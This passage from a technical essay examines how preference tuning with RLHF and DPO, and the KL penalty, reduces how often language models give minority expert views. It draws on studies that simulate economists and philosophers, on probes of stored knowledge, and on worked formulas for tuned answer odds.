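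Each method's score is its total variation distance from the real responses, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions match. GPT-4's distance was 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote out 30 answers, and 0.550 when its token probabilities were used. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.363, so GPT-4's token probabilities were less accurate than that. Across five models, the error was 9% to 44% larger when the model simulated a group by writing out 30 answers than when it described the group's opinions by stating percentages.

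Newer models show the same gap between stated distributions and sampled answers. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on personality surveys and economic games. For first moves in the games, Opus 5's stated distribution was 8.85 points from the human one on a 100-point scale, while its sampled answers were 26.7 points away. For GPT 5.6 Sol, the distances were 6.54 and 24.9. In the dictator game, where a player decides how much money to share with someone else, the sampled answers of all nine commercial models were exactly the same distance from those of human players, probably because the models all chose the same division almost every time. Models that other researchers had trained on behavioural data tended to do better when sampled.

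Meister and colleagues argue that token probabilities underestimate what models can do. That's right if the aim is to predict a survey, but a tester who wants to know how often users will see B needs the model's actual behaviour, even when that behaviour matches public opinion badly. In one experiment, they told a model the chance that a biased coin would land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities were often far from that chance, while the percentages the model stated were close to it. Someone who sampled single flips would still have got the distorted results, because the software samples from the token probabilities.

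A model might state that 30% of specialists hold B and still answer A in 99 samples out of 100. It has information about the disagreement, but its answers to questions about the subject rarely reflect it. Testers should treat stated shares as evidence of what the model can report, and samples as evidence of how it answers. Prompting for stated shares may also help recover missing views, as a later section explains.

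The wording of the question also affects what is measured. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and whether most people would. The two answers differed only about 10% of the time. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, rejected the saying that 80% of success is showing up, but correctly predicted that most people would accept it. A tester who asks "How likely is B?" may get the model's estimate of whether B is true, of how many experts believe it, or of how many ordinary people do. The question should name the population, and the tester should ask it several times, because the stated percentage is sampled and can vary between runs.

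### Correct answers that never appear

An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples probably has a probability below 0.3%, but the model may still contain information that favours it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this with about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. They drew 1,000 answers to each question at temperature 1 from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and another language model marked the answers. The dataset's correct answer was missing in 64% of cases, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

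They then ranked the candidates in four ways. Three used only the model's output probabilities: the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The fourth used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. Each ranking's score was the share of pairs in which it put a correct answer above an incorrect one. The probe scored 40% higher on average than the best of the other three, with the gap ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

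For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% on a stricter test, which also required that no other wording of the correct answer had appeared. If this applies to expert disagreements, a view could be missing from every sample even though a probe of the model's activations ranks it first.

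Villuri and colleagues later found that much of this "hidden" information can be read from a model's output scores. When their smallest model answered "yes" to all 1,200 conclusions, a probe could still tell valid from invalid ones. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, the probe scored the valid one higher 96% of the time, and the model's "yes" score minus its "no" score was higher for the valid one 89% of the time. But "yes" scored above "no" for every conclusion, so the model's answer never changed. Moving the cutoff between the two answers raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe was less than one percentage point better than the output scores. The smallest base model already had a strong bias towards "yes", so preference tuning did not create the problem.

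This is a good reason to check output probabilities before claiming that a model has hidden information. It doesn't fully explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because adjusting a single cutoff between "yes" and "no" cannot make a model write a name it never produces. Villuri and colleagues raise another difficulty by showing that, when their models wrote conclusions freely, ten visible features, such as answer length, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The correct answers that Gekhman and colleagues added came from a dataset, and may have looked different from the models' own wrong answers.

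Larger models also fail to produce facts that they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it after reading the preceding text in the article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this test, but without written reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when asked ordinary questions. Facts from rarely visited pages were especially hard to recall. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact had to pass only one of two tests to count as stored but four out of four to count as recalled.

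Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts these reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found a similar effect on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. They switched reasoning on and off in the same models and drew up to 100 answers to each question. Reasoning raised pass@k throughout, and in some cases nearly doubled it at high k. Some of the gain remained when they replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times, so the extra computation helped even when the text had no useful content. An answer that seems missing with reasoning off may appear with it on, so testers should compare models in the same mode.

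All this work concerns facts with known answers. The probe in the first study learned from about 2,000 questions whose answers had already been marked. Nobody can mark the answers to an open dispute, so a tester couldn't check whether a probe was detecting truth or merely the majority view. A model can pass the test for stored facts by completing a sentence from an article on Wegener, which shows that it has stored what he believed, but it may still give his view no probability when asked whether continents move.

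### Summarizing a distribution in one number

B's share is the most direct result for a single question. Comparing many questions, or questions with many possible answers, requires a summary.

Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. It is the sum of each answer's probability times the logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed: H = −Σ p log p. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0, and an even split between two answers has 1 bit. The 90/10 example has 0.47 bits, which falls to 0.17 at a temperature of 0.6. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer has which probability, so it would be the same if tuning turned 90% for A into 90% for B. Estimates from small samples are usually too low because the samples miss rare answers.

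Jensen-Shannon distance compares two distributions, such as a model's answers before and after tuning, or a model's answers and a survey of experts. The calculation uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each distribution from the average of the two, m. For a distribution p, this divergence is Σ p log(p/m). The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the average of the two divergences. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. If 30% of a field holds B and a model gives it 10%, the distance is 0.22. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 increases the distance to 0.34. Some papers leave out the square root and report the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so their figures are smaller.

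The Vendi score estimates the effective number of distinct answers, allowing for answers that are partly alike. The tester gives every pair of samples a similarity from 0 to 1, usually with another model, and puts these values in a table. The tester then divides the table by the number of samples and finds its eigenvalues, which are numbers that add up to 1 and act like the shares of separate answers. The score is e raised to the entropy of these shares, using natural logarithms. The 90/10 example scores 1.38 if A and B have a similarity of 0, and 1.30 if their similarity is 0.5. The result depends heavily on how the tester measures similarity. If the measure responds to style, a hundred differently worded replies that all support A could get a high score.

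## What tuned models do with recorded expert disagreement

Nobody seems to have drawn hundreds of samples at temperature 1 from a tuned model on questions where a survey had recorded how experts split. Researchers have used two simpler methods. Some have each model answer once, either as an economist or as itself, and compare its answer with the experts' votes. Others describe real experts to a model one at a time, have it simulate each expert's answer, and compare the spread of the simulated answers with the real spread. Neither method measures how often users would see a minority expert view, but both can show whether a model's answers cluster on questions that divide experts.

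### Fifteen models and the economists' polls

The largest study of this kind uses the Clark Center's polls. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) put 885 propositions from the center's US, European and finance panels to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Between 2011 and January 2026, 179 economists had given 45,983 answers to these propositions, including abstentions. The prompt told each model that it was an expert academic economist and asked for one of five answers, one or two sentences of reasoning, and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Each model ran at temperature 0 and answered each proposition once.

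| Answer | Economists | Economists, without abstentions | Models | Inferred from the models' reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% | 22.3% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% | 24.2% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% | 18.7% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% | 13.9% |
| No opinion | 17.9% | | | |

The models almost never strongly agreed, and they chose "agree" nearly twice as often as the economists did. But the models had no option to abstain, so the column without abstentions is a fairer comparison. In that column, about 57% of the economists' votes and 60% of the models' votes are "agree" or "strongly agree", so the two groups agreed at similar rates and differed mainly in how strongly they agreed. The models were also uncertain less often and disagreed more often, although this varied widely between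 models. Grok 4.1 was uncertain about 0.7% of the propositions and disagreed with 43.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was uncertain about 32.9% and disagreed with 15.9%.

These totals combine hundreds of propositions, so they cannot show whether a model kept the minority view on any one of them. A model that always gave the majority view would still agree with some propositions and disagree with others.

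Gürdal and Torul also checked how often each model chose the economists' most common answer. The match rate ran from 45.2% for Grok 4.1 to 64.6% for Gemini 3.0 Flash, and 13 of the 15 models matched more often than the average economist, who chose their panel's most common answer 52.4% of the time. Some misses are only differences in emphasis, because a model that never strongly agrees misses every proposition where "strongly agree" was the most common answer. When answers one step away on the scale also count, the match rates rise to between 78% and 97%.

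The models matched the economists' most common vote less closely when the economists were divided. Gürdal and Torul measured the average gap in steps on the five-point scale. It grew by about 0.43 steps for each one-point increase in the standard deviation of the economists' votes, and by 0.08 steps for each ten-percentage-point increase in "uncertain" votes. They conclude that models fail on contested questions because their training text gives no unified signal.

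That conclusion depends on treating the most common vote as the right answer. Suppose 40% of a panel agrees, 35% disagrees and 25% is uncertain. A model that disagrees is marked wrong, even though about a third of the panel also disagrees. Lower match rates on divided questions could therefore mean that models still express minority expert views on those questions. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish agreement with the most common view from correctness, but their use of the word "accuracy" makes this easy to forget.

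Comparing the models with one another gives better evidence of clustering. Two models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for two economists. On the most divisive third of the propositions, the figures were 61.0% and 31.2%. Part of this gap comes from the models' narrow choice of labels. If everyone picked labels at random in the proportions in the table, two models would agree about 44% of the time and two economists about 28%. The models' agreement is still much further above chance than the economists'. Models from different developers agreed almost as often as models from the same one, so asking chatbots from five companies is a poor substitute for asking five economists.

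The models were also less likely to match more confident economists. The chance of a match fell by 1.85 percentage points on average for each extra point of an economist's confidence. Gürdal and Torul suggest that the most confident economists tend to be dissenters, whom models trained to approximate the majority view fail to match. The result could also arise because confident economists probably choose "strongly agree" more often, which the models hardly ever do. This analysis counts an economist who strongly agrees when most colleagues merely agree as a dissenter, although that is not a minority expert view in the ordinary sense. Repeating the analysis with the strong and ordinary labels merged would help to separate the two explanations.

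Thirteen of the 15 models were more likely to match Nobel laureates than other panelists voting on the same proposition, by 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points. All 15 matched American economists more often than European ones, by 3.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models may therefore be slightly more likely to match a dissenting view if its supporters are famous or American.

Some models may have learned the published results from their training data. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rose by about 0.21 steps on propositions published just after its training data ended, while Claude 3 Haiku's showed no clear change. Gürdal and Torul tested only these two models because the others had too few polls after their training cutoffs.

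### Inferring a distribution from written reasoning

Gürdal and Torul suspected that the five labels left out some of the information in the models' responses, so they also analysed the sentences of reasoning. They adapted a method from *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), a study of how likely people are to buy products.

First, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five sample justifications for each proposition, one for each answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An OpenAI embedding model then turned these samples and the tested models' reasoning into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The cosine similarity of two lists measures how closely they point in the same direction. If s_k is the similarity between a model's reasoning and the sample for answer k, the probability of that answer is:

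π_k = exp(s_k / 0.01) / Σ_j exp(s_j / 0.01)

Dividing by 0.01 greatly magnifies small differences. If the reasoning has a similarity of 0.80 to the "agree" sample, 0.79 to the "strongly agree" sample, and much less to the others, "agree" gets 73% and "strongly agree" gets 27%.

By this method, "strongly agree" had an average probability of 22.3% based on the models' reasoning, although the models chose that label only 0.1% of the time. "Strongly disagree" averaged 13.9%, several times its share among the economists. Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models suppress strong convictions when they choose a label, and that RLHF is the most plausible cause.

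The evidence for this is weak. The inferred probabilities are fairly even, as they would be if the method could not tell the five positions apart and gave each 20%. For every model, the average position inferred from the reasoning also tracked the economists' average vote less closely than the chosen labels did. The reasoning may differ from the label, as Gürdal and Torul believe, but a noisy measurement would produce the same result. They could test the method on justifications written by economists whose votes are known. They also point out that using Claude to write the samples may favour Claude models in this part of the study.

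The method takes a single piece of reasoning written at temperature 0 and estimates which positions the text resembles. Even if the method works well, it doesn't measure the model's output distribution. If the reasoning is vague, the method could spread probability widely across positions even when the model would choose "agree" in all of 100 samples.

### Simulating philosophers one at a time

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, collected the profiles of 277 philosophers and 5,281 of their answers to the 100 PhilPapers questions. They gave seven models each philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests, and asked them to answer as that person. The models were GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three small open models, and a version of one of these, Llama 3.1 8B, that Shi and Haupt tuned themselves. All ran at temperature 0,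 so any variety in a model's answers to a question came from differences between the profiles.

Shi and Haupt scored answers from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept", and calculated the variance for each question. The real philosophers' average variance was 0.062. The models' ranged from 0.026 for GPT-5.1 to 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the human variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times higher. On ten questions, Claude gave the same answer for every profile. Under another coding described on the project page, the human variance is 1.8 to 3.6 times higher. The finding that the models vary less seems solid, but the size of the gap depends on the coding.

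Variance can fall even when minority expert views remain. If 80% of philosophers accept a view and 20% reject it, the variance is 0.16, but if the same shares only lean towards or against it, the variance is 0.04. Some of the models did prefer milder answers. More than half of Qwen's answers were "lean toward", and more than half of Mistral's were "agnostic". As with the economists, counting the answers on each side would be more useful here than measuring the overall spread.

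The comparison is also uneven because the real philosophers answered only 19% of the questions, which left about 53 respondents per question. They tended to answer in their own areas of expertise, where they may hold stronger views. The models answered between 36% and 70% of the questions, often for philosophers who had skipped them.

The models overstated the link between philosophers' specialisms and their views. The strongest correlation between a philosopher's background and a view was 0.29 in the full PhilPapers survey, while the strongest correlations in the models' answers ranged from 0.66 to 0.93. The highest came from GPT-5.1, which almost always assigned specialists in the philosophy of biology the view that personal identity is biological. Specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason,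 but in the models' answers this gap averaged 69 points.

Theism shows how this can hide a minority. About 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. GPT-5.1's responses have a correlation of 0.88 between this specialism and theism, which Shi and Haupt count as an accurate match. But a correlation that high means the model assigned theism to the religion specialists and almost nobody else. Few philosophers specialize in religion, so most theists work in other areas, and GPT-5.1 would miss most of them, even though it can easily produce a theist when the profile suggests one.

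*The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* reports that these exaggerated links are associated with the loss of variety, but does not claim that they cause it. The connection is plausible, because a model that bases its answers on specialism will assign nearly identical answers to everyone in the same specialism.

### How much a profile can reveal

A model may also produce too little variety because the profiles contain too little information. Suppose three finance chiefs have identical profiles but rate their optimism about the economy at 40, 60 and 80. The best guess for each is 60, so a good forecaster would answer 60 all three times and their disagreement would be lost.

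The law of total variance describes this effect. If Y is a person's answer and X is the profile, then:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The first term is the variance between the average answers for different profiles, and the second is the variance among people with the same profile. A model that outputs its best guess for each profile can reproduce only the first term. Sampling at temperature 0 has a similar effect. If no profile contains information that predicts dissent, every simulated expert gives the majority view.

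In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate 6,075 responses by chief financial officers to a survey on economic optimism between 2002 and 2025. The simulated scores varied less than the real ones, with a standard deviation within a quarter that averaged 75% of the real figure. This ratio was only 26% for people answering the survey for the first time, and 90% when the prompt included a person's earlier answers.

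Graham and colleagues mention tuning on human feedback as a known cause of such narrowing. But the same tuned model produced both the 26% and the 90%, so much of the difference must come from the prompt. The 90% is higher partly because the earlier answers in the prompt already contain much of the real variation. Graham and colleagues also asked the model for each score three times, and differences between these repeated calls accounted for only about 4% of the total variance. The model evidently gave each profile almost the same score every time, so more samples would have added little variety.

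Models that were never tuned on preferences may have the same problem. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compares language models with statistical models trained on labeled survey answers, and suggests that language models may be preferable when capturing the variety in a population matters more than predicting individuals accurately.

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) also found too little variety among simulated members of the public. Their answers had only 23% to 24% of the standard deviation of real answers in the World Values Survey, a large international poll. By the same measure, Shi and Haupt's simulated philosophers had roughly 65% to 83% of the real spread. The profiles and questions differed too much between the two studies to conclude that models represent experts better than the public.

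*Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) seems at first to show the opposite. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera used GPT-3.5-turbo to simulate 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. The average ratings of the real and simulated groups differed by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers, and they describe the real and simulated groups' views as very similar.

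The human ratings varied much more than the simulated ones, with a standard deviation that was on average 14.7 points higher for physicists and 12.2 points higher for philosophers. The simulated ratings usually formed a single hump, whereas the human ones were spread across the scale or piled up at one end. Averages don't show this difference, because an average of 50 can come from a field in which everyone is undecided or from two equal camps that reject each other's views. The prompts for philosophers stated each person's position in the debate, so the model did not have to produce the minority views unaided.

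There is much less evidence from security experts. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) asked six models to play six professionals who monitor computer networks for attacks. They ran each model ten times and report that the models' answers varied less than the real experts' and tended to be moderate. Six people are too few to establish how much a profession disagrees. The analysis also removed some of the models' variety by keeping only the most frequent answer or the median from the ten runs, so a minority answer that a model gave in three of the ten runs would have been lost.

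The models rarely agreed with one another when they played the six experts, whereas Gürdal and Torul's models agreed often. When Giarimpampa and colleagues asked the models how a whole population of practitioners would answer, the models gave too much probability to rare options. Asking a model to describe a profession may therefore exaggerate minority views, even if asking it to play one member at a time leaves them out.

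### When a model prefers the minority view

Thin profiles cannot explain the results when researchers ask models for their own views. The LessWrong post *llms views on philosophy 2026* (2026) reports several models' answers to the PhilPapers survey, with five runs per model at the default temperature. Every model accepted a priori knowledge, which doesn't depend on experience, in every run, and no model answered that one should push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley.

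On some questions, the models favoured a position that most philosophers do not hold. About 83% of their answers supported revising the categories people use for race, compared with 32% of philosophers. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a smaller sum that you could also take. Claude Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2 took only the closed box ("one-boxing") every time, far more often than philosophers do.

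A model can favour a minority expert view very consistently. Entropy measures how evenly the model divides its answers but not which view it leaves out, so testers also need to record which experts hold each position.

Five runs are also very few. A model that gives a minority answer 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of not giving it in any of five runs. The two models clearly prefer one box, but they might still take both boxes fairly often.

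### Tuning a model on philosophers' answers

Gürdal and Torul attribute the missing "strongly agree" votes to RLHF, but they didn't test any base models. Shi and Haupt didn't compare the commercial models with their base versions either. The clustering could have come from pretraining, any stage of post-training, or the prompts, so neither study shows that standard preference tuning caused it.

Shi and Haupt ran one before-and-after test, using DPO on Llama 3.1 8B. They call the starting model "base", meaning Llama before their own tuning, but it was probably already instruction-tuned, since about 94% of its replies followed the required format.

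The 3,434 training pairs came from the answers of 226 philosophers in the 2009 PhilPapers survey. In each pair, the preferred response was the philosopher's real position and the rejected response was its opposite. The preferred responses therefore included dissenters' answers, and raters had no chance to favor the more popular or agreeable side.

Even so, the average entropy of the answers to each question fell by about 9%, from 0.662 to 0.605 bits. On 15 questions, the tuned model gave all the simulated philosophers the same answer. The average variance fell by about a third, from 0.042 to 0.028. Variance probably fell more than entropy because the tuned model gave noticeably more "agnostic" answers, which are in the middle of the scale.

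The effect varied greatly between questions. Entropy fell from 0.69 bits to zero on whether consciousness is identical to brain states, and from 1.19 to 0.71 on whether abortion is permissible. But it rose from 0.53 to 1.42 on whether some statements are true purely because of what their words mean. A tester who looked at only a few questions could easily conclude that DPO had increased the variety of answers.

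Some of the missing variety may have moved into replies that the entropy figures exclude. After tuning, replies proposing a "combination of views" rose from 686 to 2,312. Shi and Haupt counted these replies as failures because a combination wasn't one of the permitted answers.

Tuning also brought the correlations between answers to different questions closer to those in the human data. For example, philosophers who accept physicalism, the view that everything is physical, also tend to be atheists. Shi and Haupt calculated such correlations for every pair of questions and compared their overall distribution with the human one. Tuning reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions from 0.155 to 0.062. Most of this improvement was in how strong the correlations tend to be. The match with the human data on which pairs of questions are linked stayed poor, rising only from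 0.064 to 0.083, where 1 would be perfect.

This test shows that training on preference pairs can reduce variety even when the pairs include dissenters. It involved one small model and an unusual set of preferences, so it is weak evidence about tuning on raters' choices between ordinary chatbot replies. Shi and Haupt suggest that the model may have overfitted, that they had too little data, or that DPO itself pushes a model towards a single "correct" position. Supervised fine-tuning on the same philosophers' answers would have helped show whether DPO was responsible.

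The data may also have made disagreement hard to preserve. The 2009 answers came without details of the philosophers' backgrounds, so the model may have had little basis for learning when to give a dissenter's answer. If one answer to a question is preferred in 70 pairs and the opposite answer in 30, and nothing in the prompts explains the difference, training pushes the model toward both answers, but more strongly toward the majority's.

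## How preference tuning changes the odds of a minority answer

In theory, how often a tuned model gives a minority answer depends on how likely each answer was before tuning, how strongly raters prefer one to the other, and how heavily training penalizes the model for changing. So if 70 training pairs favour one answer and 30 favour its opposite, the model will usually not give the two answers 70% and 30% of the time. A short formula combines these quantities and shows how a mild preference among raters can make a minority answer almost disappear. Testers can compare the formula's predictions with a real model's answers.

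### Balancing reward against the penalty

Let π₀(y) be the probability of an answer y before tuning, π(y) its probability afterwards, and R(y) its reward. RLHF tries to maximize:

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the tuned and starting distributions, which is zero if they are identical. The coefficient β sets the strength of this penalty.

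*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible π with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives:

R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, log π(y) must equal log π₀(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives:

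π(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective has a single peak, so no other distribution does as well. Dividing the result for B by the result for A removes Z:

π(B)/π(A) = π₀(B)/π₀(A) × exp((R(B) − R(A))/β)

Tuning therefore multiplies the odds between two answers by a factor that depends only on their reward gap and β, not on whether either answer is rare or true. The odds of B against A fall only if B has the lower reward.

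*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts that physicists and control theorists used this exponential formula long before chatbot tuning existed. DPO also builds on the formula, expressing the reward through the model's own probabilities, so its ideal result is the same as RLHF's.

### Turning raters' choices into a reward gap

Developers usually convert raters' choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B is:

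exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Developers fit the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. If a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the fitted reward for A minus the fitted reward for B is ln(p/(1 − p)). For p = 60%, that is ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

In the running example, the odds of B against A start at 1 to 9. With β = 1, tuning multiplies them by 1/1.5, which gives 2 to 27, so B falls from 10% to about 6.9%. With β = 0.1, the exponent is ten times larger, so the factor becomes (1/1.5)^10, or about 0.017, and B falls to about 0.19%. A tester would then need about 1,560 samples for a 95% chance of seeing B at least once, compared with 29 before tuning.

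The table shows B's share after ideal tuning from a 10% start.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14.3% | 86.5% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 51% | 9.6% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 6.9% | 0.19% | practically zero |
| 75% | 3.6% | 0.0002% | practically zero |

If raters are indifferent, B keeps its share at any β. If 60% of them prefer B, its share grows, and B overtakes A once β drops below about 0.18. A weak penalty therefore favours whichever answer raters prefer, even slightly, regardless of which was more common at the start.

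A 60–40 split is only mildly lopsided. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two earlier projects with trained labelers. If every comparison were equally divisive, a 37% disagreement rate between two raters would correspond to a split of about 75–25.

A tenfold drop in B's probability doesn't prove that raters disliked B. If B falls from 10% to 1% and β was 0.1, the formula implies a reward gap of only 0.24, which corresponds to 56% of raters preferring A.

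Values of β are comparable only when the rewards use the same scale, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Bradley-Terry rewards are in units of log-odds, whereas a program that checks mathematics might give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### Why the penalty protects rare answers poorly

Researchers often call the KL penalty in RLHF "mode-seeking" because it allows a model to concentrate on one peak (mode) of the starting distribution and ignore the others. In the running example, dropping B completely produces a divergence of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105, and raises the average reward by about 0.041, which is B's 10% share times the reward gap of 0.405. With β = 1, the penalty outweighs the gain. With β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.0105, so dropping B scores higher than leaving it at 10%.

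Swapping the two distributions in the divergence gives the "forward" KL penalty, Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y)), which becomes infinite if B's probability falls to zero. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the best distribution is then βπ₀(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ again makes the probabilities add up to 1. If 60% of raters prefer A, B's probability would end at 7.3% for β = 1 and 2.0% for β = 0.1.

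GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction of the penalty matters less than people think. A large model can represent a distribution with many peaks, so what matters more is whether the distribution that training aims for has many peaks. It often doesn't, because a small difference in reward becomes a very large difference in probability. With the standard penalty, a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, two answers that started out equally likely end up with odds of more than 10^43 to 1. Their general point seems right, although the forward penalty would preserve ten times as much of B in the example with β = 0.1.

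*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. Because exp(R/β) is never zero, every answer that had some probability before tuning still has some afterwards. But this prevents collapse only in the sense that no probability reaches zero. In the table's 60% row, B's probability with β = 0.01 is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹, so B will practically never appear in a sample.

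When a question has two correct answers and a checking program gives both a reward of 1, tuning leaves their odds against each other unchanged, whatever the value of β, so the rarer answer remains less likely. If only the rarer answer is correct, the same program greatly increases its probability. With β = 0.1, a correct answer that starts at 10% would rise to 99.96%, but open expert disputes have no program to check which answer is correct.

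### Preference collapse and preference matching

Suppose a model answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time before tuning, and 90% of raters also prefer A. With β = 1, tuning multiplies B's odds of 1 to 9 by another 1 to 9, so B's share falls to 1.2%. The majority view in effect counts twice, once through the training text and once through the raters.

Xiao and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias because it arises even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call "preference collapse", the tuned model virtually ignores a minority's preferences. Without the penalty, a 51–49 split is enough to make the majority's answer the only one the model gives. Collapse also occurs with the penalty if the starting model already gives one of two responses nearly all the probability.

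Their alternative standard is preference matching, under which the probability of each response is proportional to the exponential of its reward, exp(R(y)). If 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, the model should answer A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Tuning with a KL penalty and β = 1 instead lowers B's probability from 10% to 6.9%, further from the 40% target.

Xiao and colleagues derived a penalty that leads to matching by solving the differential equation that any such penalty must satisfy at the optimum. Apart from terms that don't affect the result, the only solution is to add −log π(y) to each response's reward. On average, this bonus equals the entropy of the model's answers. It is equivalent to a KL penalty with β = 1 and a starting distribution that gives every response equal probability, which removes the bias from the training text.

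The starting model's knowledge of what normal text looks like is also lost. The number of possible token sequences is enormous, and most are gibberish that the reward model was not trained to score. When Xiao and colleagues tuned OPT-1.3B, a small model, this way, its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. They fixed this by applying the entropy bonus only to responses to which the starting model gives a reasonably high probability, and an ordinary KL penalty to the rest.

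With β = 1, the revised method reduced the divergence between each model's probabilities for pairs of responses and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Both models matched the reward model better, but their answers did not necessarily become more varied. Llama's average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and its measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

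The evidence that collapse already happens in practice is also fairly indirect. Xiao and colleagues drew two responses to each prompt and found that the starting model often gave one of them nearly all of their combined probability. They suggest that length may be the reason, since the probability of a response shrinks with every added token. A short reply and a long reply that both support A would show the same imbalance, so the imbalance is weak evidence about minority views.

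Preference matching has the same difficulty with wording. If A has three equally good phrasings and B has one, a model that matches preferences over phrasings gives B a probability of only 18%, instead of the 40% suggested by the raters' choices. The standard KL formula avoids this because it multiplies the probability of every phrasing of B by the same factor.

Whether matching is even desirable depends on the question, and Xiao and colleagues intend it only for prompts where no single answer is correct.

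### Why raters might reject a correct minority view

All of this assumes that raters prefer A. Preference tuning lowers the odds of a correct minority view only if raters mark it down, which they might do for several reasons. The best-supported reason is that they prefer familiar text.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use the term "typicality bias" for raters' preference for text to which a base model assigns high probability. They model the reward for an answer y as its real usefulness plus α log π₀(y), where π₀(y) is the base model's probability of y and a positive α indicates the bias. To measure α, they took 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. The more typical responses still tended to get higher helpfulness ratings, and the estimate of α was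 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

Inserting this reward into the formula for the optimum raises the starting probabilities to the power γ = 1 + α/β, which works like lowering the temperature. Suppose raters find A and B equally useful, α is 0.57 and β is 1. B's starting odds of 1 to 9 are raised to the power 1.57, so its probability falls from 10% to about 3.1%. With β = 0.1, B would practically disappear. Under these assumptions, familiarity alone would reduce B's probability more than a 60–40 preference for A would.

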